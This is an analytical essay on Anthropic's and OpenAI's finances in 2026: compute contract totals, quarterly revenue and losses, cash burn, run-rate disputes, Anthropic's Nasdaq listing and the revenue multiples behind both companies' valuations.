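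For Anthropic, published totals range from $441 billion to about $901 billion. They come from different versions of its prospectus and include different contracts:

| Total, $ billion | Version | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 518 | September draft | Expected minimum spending with six partners over about a decade |
| 630 | October S-1 | Seven contracts for computing services and equipment leases |
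| 441 | October S-1 | The 70% of the $630 billion that Anthropic can't cancel |
| 542–567 | October S-1 | $417 billion of contracts, plus an estimate for later capacity |
| Up to 750 | October S-1 | $475 billion of cloud purchases, plus other deals |
| 895.4 | 2 November amendment | All purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for compute |
| 900.9 | 10 November amendment | The same, updated |

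The $518 billion comes from Reuters, and Tully gives both the $630 billion and the $441 billion. Much of the difference comes from one agreement for computing on TPUs, Google's AI chips, with delivery between 2028 and 2031. Anthropic estimates it will pay $125 billion to $150 billion under this agreement, depending on how much capacity arrives and at what price. Sean points out that Anthropic leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations, so the $895.4 billion doesn't include it. Forlini adds the estimate to $417 billion of other contracts to get $542 billion to $567 billion.

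Kahn attributes the difference between $475 billion and $750 billion to chip leases, but the one large lease in the S-1 is worth $125.2 billion, which brings the total only to $600 billion. Adding the top of the TPU estimate brings it to almost exactly $750 billion. The closest match to another circulated figure, about $800 billion, is Tully's $630 billion plus the TPU estimate, which gives $755 billion to $780 billion.

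Tully's total covers seven contracts that the S-1 describes individually, while the $895.4 billion covers every purchase commitment and lease that Anthropic had signed by 30 September or entered into afterwards, according to Rijo. The totals differ by $265 billion, but Anthropic did not sign that much in new contracts in the week between the S-1 and its first amendment. Google's minimum rose by only $6.8 billion that week. Most of the rest of the difference probably comes from commitments that already existed in October, when Anthropic left the total blank.

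The commitments to individual suppliers are easier to follow:

| $ billion | September draft | October S-1 | 2 November amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, minimum | 111.1 | 114.5 | 121.3 |
| Amazon, minimum | 110.0 | 110.0 | 110.0 |
| Microsoft, minimum | 31.4 | 44.9 | 44.9 |
| Equipment leases | 161.2 (linked to Broadcom) | 125.2 (one lease, before interest) | – |
| xAI, maximum | 84.5 | 120.5 | – |

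The draft's five lines add up to $498.2 billion, which leaves about $20 billion of the $518 billion for a sixth partner. Reuters reported that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of the total or had to pay it regardless of usage. The Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom-linked lines total $413.7 billion, or 80% of $518 billion, so they are probably the fixed part.

Anthropic has committed to minimum spending in its cloud contracts with Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If it spends less than the minimum at Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference, with some adjustments and exceptions. According to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, it can leave a contract only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the problem, although it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers. Sean calculates that the three minimums average about $34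 billion a year, more than seven times Anthropic's 2025 revenue.

The agreements with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company (SpaceXAI in the S-1), are much easier to leave. Anthropic's spending under them should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026, but from early 2027 either side can end them on 90 days' notice. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would owe at most about $22 billion for December through June, compared with the $120.5 billion maximum. The same terms let xAI withdraw the capacity, which is a risk for Anthropic if computing is scarce.

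Zinner therefore warns against adding up all the disclosed amounts to find what Anthropic must pay regardless of use. The $441 billion is the best published figure for that obligation, but it covers only the seven contracts in the October filing, and Anthropic has since raised its minimum with Google.

The dates of the payments matter as much as their total. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the 12 months after 30 September 2026 and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest, about half of the total, falls due between 2031 and 2045.

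### What OpenAI's figures count

OpenAI's figures of about $600 billion and $750 billion are spending forecasts, while Anthropic's totals mostly count signed contracts. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI gave investors the $600 billion figure in February 2026 as a target for compute spending through 2030. By July it had raised the forecast to $750 billion, according to Hess (2026) in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B*.

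A presentation OpenAI prepared the same month for a computing deal gives an even higher figure of $856 billion for "compute and infrastructure" from 2026 to 2030. Stan notes that the February target covered only compute, so the categories may differ. Including infrastructure could also explain the gap between the two July figures.

The $1.4 trillion of computing deals that OpenAI had announced by November 2025 run for eight years, an average of about $175 billion a year. The $600 billion target ends in 2030 and averages about $120 billion a year, a smaller drop than the totals suggest.

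OpenAI's $665 billion in purchase commitments on 31 March 2026 is most comparable to Anthropic's $900.9 billion, since both figures count contracts. *OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*, by 鲍 and 张, describes OpenAI's promises to spend $250 billion on Microsoft's cloud and $138 billion over eight years with Amazon. The $665 billion probably includes much of both deals. If it includes both in full, other suppliers account for $277 billion. How much of the total OpenAI could cancel isn't public.

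Comparisons between the companies often mix signed contracts with spending forecasts. *Anthropic’s $517B vs OpenAI’s $750B Compute Race* (Parekh, 2026), for instance, compares Anthropic's signed deals with OpenAI's spending forecast in its headline. Anthropic has more in signed contracts, $900.9 billion to OpenAI's $665 billion, though OpenAI's figure is more than seven months older and it may have signed more since. OpenAI will probably spend more by 2030. It expects to spend $750 billion or more, while Anthropic's existing contracts account for $451.6 billion. Anthropic's figure leaves out most of 2026, the TPU estimate and any future contracts, so the real gap is likely to be smaller.

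OpenAI describes its approach as "partnering rather than owning" and says it commits capital in stages as demand appears. IFR, a capital markets publication, reports bank projections that more than $80 billion of OpenAI's deferred commitments will fall due in 2026. But OpenAI's forecasts of about $36 billion in revenue and $25 billion to $27 billion in cash burn would allow only roughly $62 billion of cash spending on everything, including salaries. Either suppliers will finance or postpone some of the $80 billion, or OpenAI will burn more cash than it projected.

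Financing from partners can also explain how OpenAI's expected burn for 2026 to 2030 fell from about $305 billion in May to $278 billion in July while its compute forecast rose. Stan argues that partners pay for much of the construction. OpenAI then pays them over time, so the financing mostly delays the cost.

### Fixed bills and customers who pay by use

Anthropic, which is short of computing capacity, told investors that capacity under short-term commitments costs significantly more than comparable capacity under multi-year ones. But multi-year contracts commit it to fixed payments, while about 80% of its revenue comes from customers who pay by use. Kahn reports that Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June 2026, which would cover only 15% of the $70.7 billion due in the year after September. Contracted revenue understates likely sales because it leaves out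 usage that customers haven't committed to, but it is a fair measure of the revenue Anthropic can count on.

A worked case shows what happens if sales disappoint. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic's revenue ran at $67.8 billion a year. Its operating costs other than compute ran at about $22.7 billion, without a non-cash charge for charitable donations. Suppose those other costs stay the same, customers pay as they use the service, and Anthropic buys no computing beyond its commitments:

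| Year to September 2027, $ billion | Revenue doubles | Revenue stays flat | Revenue falls 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 135.6 | 67.8 | 47.5 |
| Compute commitments due | 70.7 | 70.7 | 70.7 |
| Other operating costs | 22.7 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| **Cash gained or used** | **+42.2** | **−25.6** | **−45.9** |

If compute costs fell in line with sales, a 30% drop in revenue would cut Anthropic's compute bill by $21 billion. If those costs are fixed, the whole loss of revenue comes out of its cash. The table somewhat overstates the effect on cash because the other costs include staff shares and cloud marketplace fees, which would fall with sales. Anthropic could also cancel the xAI agreements.

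Anthropic started with $131.9 billion, enough to cover a year of any of these outcomes. The following years are more demanding, with commitments averaging about $117 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030, if the $451.6 billion includes the first year's payments. With other costs unchanged, Anthropic would need about $140 billion of annual revenue, roughly twice its third-quarter pace, to cover its spending without drawing on its cash. If revenue stayed flat, its September cash would run out in spring 2029, not counting proceeds from its listing or any new financing.

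Some of that financing is conditional. Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more, but partly on condition that Anthropic meets revenue targets. Google can defer the money if Anthropic misses them, which is when Anthropic would need it most. Amazon's further $15 billion depends on computing capacity coming into service. Anthropic also had $14.8 billion of undrawn credit at the end of September.

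OpenAI faces the same mismatch, but outsiders can't work through a similar case without a payment schedule. Its plans clearly depend on fast growth. Its forecast for 2030 revenue rose from about $200 billion in the documents reported in November 2025 to more than $280 billion by February, according to Fortune (2026), and $350 billion by July.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in November 2025 that having too little computing power was a bigger and more likely danger than having too much. A month later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that his company plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still pay for its computing power if demand disappoints. Anthropic signed its Google and Amazon contracts the following spring, after its revenue had more than doubled in one quarter. A low-growth scenario drawn up that spring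 would have included far more revenue than one from December.

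## Checking the 2025 ratios against the 2026 quarters

Anthropic earned more revenue in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025, $4.73 billion against $4.585 billion. In the third quarter, its revenue was 3.7 times its 2025 total. The 2025 ratios are correct for that year, but Anthropic's growth had made most of them outdated before its accounts became public.

Annual totals can mislead during such growth. For example, a hypothetical company's revenue doubles each quarter, from $10 million to $80 million, while its costs rise by $10 million a quarter, from $60 million to $90 million. Over the year it loses $150 million on $150 million of revenue, or $1.00 per dollar of revenue. In the last quarter it loses about 13 cents per dollar, and one more doubling would make it profitable.

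Anthropic's sharp change in the first quarter of 2026 was harder to predict from its 2025 accounts. It lost $1.84 per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2025 and $1.73 in the second, or about $1.29 without the copyright settlement it probably booked in the second half. In the first quarter of 2026, revenue was 2.8 times its quarterly average for the second half of 2025, while operating costs were only 1.4 times their average for that period (1.6 times without the settlement).

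### Results by quarter

| 2026, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Nine months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic (filed, unaudited)** | | | | |
| Revenue | 4.73 | 11.56 | 16.96 | 33.24 |
| Operating result | −1.67 | +0.97 | −0.57 | −1.26 |
| Adjusted operating margin | −13% | 19% | 15% | – |
| **OpenAI (press reports of figures given to investors)** | | | | |
| Revenue | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 22.4 |
| Operating result | −9.3 | −12.3 | −13.5 | −35.1 |
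| Adjusted operating margin | −122% | −150% | −109% | – |

Anthropic's numbers come from its S-1 and the first amendment to that filing. Rijo gives the second- and third-quarter figures, and subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals gives those for the first quarter.

OpenAI's numbers are less certain because they became public through journalists. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue passed OpenAI’s for the first time last quarter* repeats the Wall Street Journal's figures for the first two quarters. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* covers the third. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) adds an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, from documents the Journal saw.

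That adjusted loss excludes stock-based compensation, which was $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026). Including it gives exactly the $13.5 billion operating loss in Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026). The first-quarter margin of about −122% comes from the newsletter Augment Pulse, which cites The Information and calls it simply an operating margin. A $9.3 billion loss on $5.7 billion of revenue is a margin of −163%, so the −122% figure almost certainly excludes stock-based compensation too.

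OpenAI's loss grew from $12.3 billion in the second quarter to $13.5 billion in the third, or from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion on the adjusted measure. Comparing the second quarter's $12.3 billion with the third quarter's adjusted $10.9 billion makes the loss appear to shrink. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, gives the $10.9 billion as OpenAI's operating losses, which could mislead readers into making this comparison.

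### The reversal in revenue and losses

| | 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue as a multiple of Anthropic's | 2.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| OpenAI's operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.60 | $1.63 | $1.84 | $1.35 |
| Anthropic's operating loss per dollar of revenue | $1.76 | $0.35 | profit of $0.08 | $0.03 |

Anthropic passed OpenAI in quarterly revenue in the second quarter of 2026, after trailing by about $1 billion in the first. Anthropic's run rate rose from $14 billion in February to $47 billion in May, while OpenAI's revenue ran at an annual pace of $23 billion to $27 billion, so Anthropic's pace probably passed OpenAI's in March or April.

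Gross reporting makes Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to OpenAI's, but it can't account for a lead this large. Nolan found in the S-1 that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces. Those marketplaces would have to keep more than 80% of each sale for net reporting to bring Anthropic's second-quarter revenue down to OpenAI's.

The gap then stopped widening in relative terms. OpenAI's revenue grew about 49% in the third quarter, while Anthropic's grew 47%, down from 144% the quarter before. Anthropic still added more in dollars, $5.4 billion to OpenAI's $3.3 billion. According to Nolan, price cuts and contractual discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million between the two quarters. Without them, and with the same usage, its revenue would have grown 52%.

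Losses changed even more. In 2025, Anthropic lost 16 cents more per dollar of revenue than OpenAI. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic lost 4 cents per dollar, while OpenAI lost $1.57, almost the same as in 2025. OpenAI's operating loss was 2.6 times Anthropic's in 2025 and about 28 times Anthropic's in those nine months. Anthropic's operating loss for the first half of 2026, which includes its weak first quarter, was $693 million, while OpenAI lost $12.3 billion in the second quarter alone.

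Landymore goes further, writing that OpenAI's third-quarter operating loss exceeded all of Anthropic's operating losses since its founding combined. This is plausible. Anthropic's operating losses for 2024, 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 total $12.3 billion, so the claim holds if the company lost less than $1.2 billion in its first three years. Its compute bill in 2023 was only $433 million.

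OpenAI's results nevertheless improved in the third quarter. Its operating costs rose by $4.5 billion for $3.3 billion of extra revenue, compared with $4 billion for $1 billion in the second quarter. Its loss per dollar of revenue fell below the 2025 level for the first time in 2026, although costs still rose by $1.36 for each extra dollar of revenue.

### Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss and its adjusted profit

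Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was one of the largest half-year losses any company has recorded, according to Nolan. The fair-value charge on its convertible financing made up $72.4 billion of it. Franzen found another $8.72 billion of non-cash charges on other financial instruments in the cash-flow statement. These charges and the $693 million operating loss add up to $81.8 billion, about $1.1 billion more than the net loss. Interest earned on Anthropic's cash probably explains much of the difference.

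The third quarter followed the same pattern on a smaller scale, with a net loss of $23.3 billion. Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) gives nine-month totals of $104 billion for the net loss and $94 billion for the charge, so roughly $22 billion of the charge fell in the third quarter. The 2025 comparison of net losses can't be repeated for 2026 yet because the reports on OpenAI's 2026 quarters don't include a net loss.

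Anthropic's adjusted operating margins look better than its operating results because of the costs they exclude. Multiplying each margin by revenue shows roughly how large those costs were:

| Anthropic, 2026, $ billion | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjusted operating result | −0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| Stock-based compensation and non-cash donations | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| **Operating result** | **−1.7** | **1.0** | **−0.6** |

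The excluded costs jumped in the third quarter because Anthropic booked $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches its employees' donations. It also spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments. In its amended S-1, Anthropic attributes the operating loss primarily to these two items.

Without the donation charge, Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8.5% of revenue, almost the same margin as in the second quarter. The donations are therefore enough to explain the swing from profit to loss. The expensive compute mainly explains why the adjusted margin, which excludes donations, fell from 19% to 15%. But if that compute had cost 11% less, Anthropic would have broken even despite the donations.

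Whether to exclude the donations depends on the purpose of the analysis. The donations have little to do with the cost of running Claude, but a company that keeps matching gifts will keep booking charges for them. The choice hardly matters for a comparison with OpenAI, because both adjusted measures exclude stock-based compensation and the gap between 15% and −109% is far too wide for the donations to close.

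An even more flattering margin, 80%, also appeared before the listing. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic expects a second adjusted profit as its IPO nears*, points out that it excludes the cost of training models. It resembles a gross margin, so the closest 2025 figure is the 40% that The Information reported, not any of the operating margins.

### Cash in 2026

Anthropic's operations generated $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, or 24 cents per dollar of revenue. In the same period of 2025, they used $1.5 billion, or $1.29 per dollar of revenue.

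OpenAI moved the other way. It now expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, according to an early December report by The Information cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). Earlier projections were $25 billion to $27 billion. If the new forecast is right, OpenAI will use about $1.30 of cash per dollar of revenue this year, about twice the 2025 rate of roughly 60 cents. Forlini doesn't say whether the $45 billion includes equipment. It seems to include more than day-to-day losses, because OpenAI's adjusted operating losses for the first nine months total only $28 billion.

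A source familiar with OpenAI's finances told Forlini that the company has $130 billion on its balance sheet. If all of that is cash, it would last nearly three years at the 2026 rate, about as long as OpenAI's much smaller balance at the end of 2025 would have lasted at the 2025 rate.

### OpenAI's run rate: $50 billion or $70 billion

OpenAI ended November 2026 with a run rate of roughly $50 billion, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited by Forlini. That was about 20% below the company's internal expectations and about the same as at the end of September. The September figure, also roughly $50 billion, is better documented because OpenAI reported it to investors.

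The higher figure of $70 billion comes from *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026), which cited unnamed sources on 29 September. Ten days later, *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (Dina, 2026) described two conflicting reports. The Financial Times had put the September figure near $50 billion, while Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected to reach $70 billion by the end of the year. Someone probably passed on a year-end expectation as a current figure. After two flat months, OpenAI would need to grow 40% in December to reach $70 billion.

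OpenAI's quarterly revenue also fits a run rate of $50 billion better than one of $70 billion. The News International's *OpenAI’s revenue run rate nears $70 billion* (2026) reported that the run rate had risen more than 70% since the start of the third quarter. Steady growth from $41 billion to $70 billion would have brought in about $13.6 billion over the quarter, but OpenAI's revenue was $10 billion. The same percentage growth from about $29 billion to $50 billion would have brought in about $9.7 billion, which is close to the actual revenue.

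It is not entirely clear how OpenAI calculates the figure. Landymore describes it as income from active subscriptions plus a year of usage income projected from recent data, which resembles Anthropic's method. But OpenAI declined to explain its calculation to Forlini, and when usage changes quickly, the length of the "recent" period affects the figure. Berber Jin, one of the Journal's reporters, complained in August that OpenAI had been "tossing out a lot of vague ARR numbers" (annual recurring revenue).

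Anthropic's run rate passed $65 billion by the end of July, in line with its annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion. The 2 November amendment left the figure for the end of October blank. Sacra estimates it at $80 billion, which would be 1.6 times OpenAI's, close to the ratio of 1.7 for third-quarter revenue.

If OpenAI's sales stay at their September level through December, its fourth-quarter revenue will be about $12.5 billion. That is 25% more than in the third quarter, because September's sales were above that quarter's monthly average. OpenAI's 2026 revenue would then be about $35 billion, or 2.7 times its 2025 revenue, which was 3.5 times its 2024 revenue. Anthropic's 2026 revenue would be about $50 billion even if its fourth quarter only matched its third. That is 10.9 times its 2025 revenue, which was 11.9 times its 2024 revenue.

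### Why the companies diverged

The usual explanation is that Anthropic won business customers, above all with tools for programmers. Landymore writes that Anthropic has "cornered" the corporate market this way, while OpenAI, with its broader consumer focus, lagged.

The evidence about business customers is favorable. At the end of September, more than 11,900 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue over the previous 12 months, and about 250 had brought at least $10 million. Anthropic's net revenue retention, which measures the change in existing customers' spending over a year, was approximately 900%. If this covers all customers and compares like periods, customers from a year earlier were spending nine times as much and supplied nearly three-quarters of third-quarter revenue, so most of the growth came from them rather than from new customers. Anthropic will probably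 lose some of this revenue, because it estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies.

Business customers also drove much of OpenAI's recovery. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that its business sales had doubled in the third quarter and made up more than half of revenue. At a run rate of $50 billion, that means business customers supplied at least $12.5 billion of the roughly $21 billion increase. Even so, OpenAI's business revenue for the quarter was probably not much more than $5 billion, while Anthropic's usage-based sales would have been about $13.6 billion if they kept their 80% share from the first half.

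The case for coding tools in particular is weaker, because the reported quarterly figures don't separate coding from other uses. Coding agents fit the pattern of heavy, usage-based spending by existing customers, and OpenAI has responded by combining its own coding tool, Codex, with ChatGPT and a web browser in a "super app". Forlini also quotes an early tester of GPT-6.2 who wouldn't recommend it over Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. One tester's opinion is weak evidence, although the Journal's sources also partly blame the model's poor reception for the flat run rate since September. Competition from Google and customers' caution about spending could also explain the flat run rate.

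Sales growth alone doesn't explain why OpenAI's losses stayed so high. OpenAI still pays to serve ChatGPT's free users, and The Next Web reports that it cut prices on two of its latest models after corporate customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones. OpenAI began showing advertisements in February, but by August they brought in only about $1 billion a year. Anthropic has fewer such costs and told investors that it was using its computing more efficiently. Its compute bill fell from $1.60 per dollar of revenue in 2025 to 55 cents in the first half of 2026. The fall could reflect better engineering, higher sales on capacity Anthropic was already paying for, or both. The ratio stopped improving in the third quarter, at roughly 58 cents, once Anthropic had to rent more capacity at short notice.

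## Drawing out what the figures mean for each share offering

Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026, and OpenAI plans to list in 2027. At the offer price, buyers valued Anthropic at 327 times its 2025 revenue, so they can't have based their decision on that year's results. OpenAI's future shareholders will find 2025 harder to ignore, because the company still loses about as much per dollar of revenue as it did then.

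### Anthropic's offering and first weeks of trading

Anthropic set a price range of $70 to $78 a share and then sold at $83. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) puts the proceeds at about $81 billion, or $107.3 billion with a private sale of shares at the same price. Both totals are now out of date because the underwriting banks used their full option to buy another 147 million shares at $83, as Anthropic (2026) announced the day after trading began.

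| What the total counts | Shares, million | $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Initial public offering | 980 | 81.3 |
| Public offering with the banks' extra shares | 1,127 | 93.5 |
| Initial public offering plus private sale | 1,293 | 107.3 |
| Public offering with extra shares, plus private sale | 1,440 | 119.5 |

Anthropic received about $117.6 billion of the $119.5 billion, before fees, and existing shareholders who sold in the offering received the rest. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, each sold more than $280 million of stock, according to Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*.

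Anthropic's claim to the largest listing ever depends on the extra shares. SpaceX held the previous record with its $85.7 billion listing in June, which is more than $81.3 billion but less than $93.5 billion. (SpaceX's figure probably includes its own banks' extra shares.)

The private buyers were AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an arm of the chipmaker TSMC. They make chips or run data centres, so they gain when Anthropic spends more on computing. Their $26 billion is therefore weaker evidence that $83 was a fair price than the same sum from investors with no other reason to buy.

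The offer price was above the range but below earlier hopes. In October Tully gave an anticipated valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion, while $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. Trading has since been volatile:

| 2026 | Share price | Compared with $83 | Company value, $ trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November, open | $111.50 | +34% | 2.01 |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% | 1.76 |
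| Following week, low | $73.85 | −11% | 1.33 |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% | 1.92 |
| 7 December, close | $115.68 | +39% | 2.09 |

The last column scales the $1.5 trillion in proportion to the share price. The late November prices come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the first and latest closes come from Moadel's *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (2026).

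The shares rose 57% from the low to the 7 December close, although Anthropic published no new quarterly results in between. A wider sell-off in technology stocks explains part of the fall. The small number of shares on sale probably made the swings larger, since the public offering covered only about 6% of the company.

Index funds may also have pushed the price up. MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was due to add Anthropic to its global indexes at the close on 30 November, and the shares rose 15.9% that day. The analytics firm Intropic had estimated that funds tracking indexes could buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering. Those funds buy whatever is in the index, so their purchases are weak evidence of Anthropic's prospects. The supply of shares will increase because existing holders will soon be free to sell another 165 million, about 15% of the number in the public offering.

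### Why reports give Anthropic different values

Reports of the listing gave Anthropic two valuations at the same price of $83 per share, about $1.2 trillion and about $1.5 trillion. The lower figure counts the roughly 14.5 billion existing shares. The higher, fully diluted figure also counts options and similar rights, for a total of about 18 billion shares.

Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* had a similar mismatch on the first day of trading. It listed a market value of $1.27 trillion next to a headline about a $1.5 trillion company. It also listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding, which would have been worth only $728 billion at the listed price of $96.

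That share count probably covers only Class A shares, the class the public can buy. Moadel's valuation of Anthropic at about $905 billion on 8 December seems to use the same count, and so to leave out more than half of the company. Adding the banks' 147 million extra shares to 7.58 billion and multiplying by that day's price of $117.05 gives $904 billion.

The $1.5 trillion figure is the right one to compare with OpenAI's valuations, because valuations in private funding rounds normally include options and similar rights too. They are also usually "post-money", meaning they include the cash the company is raising.

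### OpenAI's plans for 2027

OpenAI's expected listing date has moved back since it submitted its confidential draft in June. That month Altman told staff to expect a listing "within the next year", according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI CEO Tells Staff to Expect IPO ‘Within the Next Year’* (2026). In August the chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told employees OpenAI would list in 2027, or sooner if business kept going well. *OpenAI’s ‘leader in waiting’ Greg Brockman on going public* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Brockman said on 8 December that 2027 was still the most likely year. The Financial Times expects the listing in the first half of 2027.

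OpenAI's executives and the press have given several reasons for waiting:

- **Cash.** Friar said the $122 billion that OpenAI raised in March gave it plenty of room, according to 金融界's *消息称OpenAI首席财务官告知员工：公司最迟将于2027年上市* (2026).
- **Valuation.** Altman was reportedly holding out for $1 trillion, according to Dina (2026), in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*.
- **Conditions in 2026.** Altman told Fortune in September that listing this year would be ill-advised. The headline of Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, links the wait to concern about AI safety.

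The cash explanation is believable, because OpenAI has enough cash for about two years even if it spends as fast as it forecast in July. The valuation explanation has weakened, since OpenAI was asking private investors for a valuation of well over $1 trillion by September. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid publishing a prospectus this autumn, when investors would have compared its large second-quarter operating loss with Anthropic's operating profit.

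OpenAI's current private funding round has gone badly. In September it set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. It then cut the target to as much as $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and gave investors more time to commit. It has secured about $11 billion, according to a Financial Times report cited in Faisal's *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (2026). HedgeCo.Net's *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026) reports that investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue are leading the round, and that its terms could still change.

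Altman said in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply. He benefits if investors believe this, and OpenAI's funding round is evidence against it, at least at the price the company wants.

### Value compared with revenue

Investors often compare companies by dividing their value by their revenue. The result, called a revenue multiple, is useful for companies that don't yet make a profit. It also depends heavily on which period's revenue goes into it:

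| | Value, $ billion | Multiple of 2025 revenue | Multiple of Q3 2026 revenue, annualized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May funding round | 965 | 210 | 14 |
| Anthropic, at $83 a share | 1,500 | 327 | 22 |
| Anthropic, 7 December close | 2,090 | 456 | 31 |
| OpenAI, March funding round | 852 | 65 | 21 |
| OpenAI, current funding round | 1,250 | 96 | 31 |

Anthropic looks more than three times as expensive as OpenAI relative to 2025 revenue, both in the spring funding rounds and at the autumn prices. Relative to third-quarter revenue, it was about 30% cheaper in both comparisons. By 7 December, the rise in Anthropic's share price had eliminated that discount.

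Using third-quarter revenue for the spring rounds counts sales that had not happened yet. Using revenue from the quarter in which each round closed gives multiples of 21 for Anthropic and 37 for OpenAI, so Anthropic was still cheaper. But in May, Anthropic's investors had only one complete 2026 quarter available, the first, which gives a multiple of 51. They were relying on the company's run rate, which had reached $47 billion by then.

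Anthropic's revenue would be 6 to 10% lower on a net basis. Its multiple would then be 24 or 25 at $83, still below OpenAI's, and 33 to 34 at the 7 December price, slightly above OpenAI's.

Equal multiples are surprising because Anthropic came close to breaking even in the third quarter while OpenAI's operating loss exceeded its revenue. Investors could reasonably pay the same multiple for OpenAI if they expected it to grow faster or eventually become more profitable.

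The simpler explanation is that the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI is asking for is too high. Investors have so far committed only a little over half of the money OpenAI wants to raise at that price. At the same multiple as Anthropic's offering, OpenAI would be worth about $885 billion, close to its March valuation.

### What buyers of Anthropic's shares had to believe

People who bought at $83 disregarded most of Anthropic's 2025 results, including an operating loss larger than its revenue. This was largely reasonable, because Anthropic had since published nine months of 2026 results with seven times the revenue and a much smaller operating loss.

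There was less reason to disregard how Anthropic had grown. In the S-1, the company attributes its growth partly to the early stage of the AI market and to customers' rapid initial expansion. *Anthropic's IPO filing reveals where OpenAI could have the upper hand* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's warning that "we cannot assure you that it will continue to grow at all". Such warnings are standard in a prospectus, but this one is consistent with the slowdown to 47% growth in the third quarter.

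The prospectus also stressed that Anthropic's computing bills are largely fixed while its customers can leave. The $117.6 billion raised in the offering reduces this risk. If revenue stayed flat, Anthropic's cash would last until late 2030 instead of spring 2029. Buyers were partly paying for this protection, since Anthropic's cash after the offering was roughly $250 billion, or a sixth of the company's value at $83 a share.

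A simple calculation shows how much growth the price requires. Suppose a buyer wants a return of 10% a year for five years, and that in 2031 investors will value Anthropic at 25 times its annual net profit, a fairly generous multiple for a large established company. Anthropic pays no dividends and issues no more shares. At $83, the company must then be worth $2.4 trillion in 2031 and earn about $97 billion a year. The revenue it needs depends on its net profit margin, the share of revenue left after all costs and taxes:

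| Net margin in 2031 | Revenue needed, bought at $83 | Growth per year | Revenue needed, bought at $115.68 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | $644 billion | 57% | $898 billion | 68% |
| 25% | $387 billion | 42% | $539 billion | 51% |
| 35% | $276 billion | 32% | $385 billion | 41% |

(Growth starts from annualized third-quarter revenue of $67.8 billion.)

Anthropic grew more in the third quarter alone than the middle row requires in a year at $83, so that row looks possible. But five years is a long time to sustain 42% annual growth. For comparison, OpenAI forecasts 2030 revenue of $350 billion, which few would consider conservative.

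The margin is harder to support from the accounts. A net margin of 25% requires an operating margin of about 32% before tax. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute and about 34 cents on other costs, excluding the donation charge. If other costs stayed at that share, compute would have to fall by about 24 cents, to about 34 cents. It fell by much more than that between 2025 and mid-2026, but then stopped falling.

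Price competition could make the margin harder to reach. Software engineers have been moving to OpenAI's models after price cuts, according to a report in The Information that Forlini cites, and Anthropic has responded with its own discounts. Jonathan Tower, who runs the venture capital firm Catapult, told her that investors were confusing the size of the AI opportunity with the profits of the companies pursuing it. He argued that AI could transform the economy and still produce spectacular investment losses.

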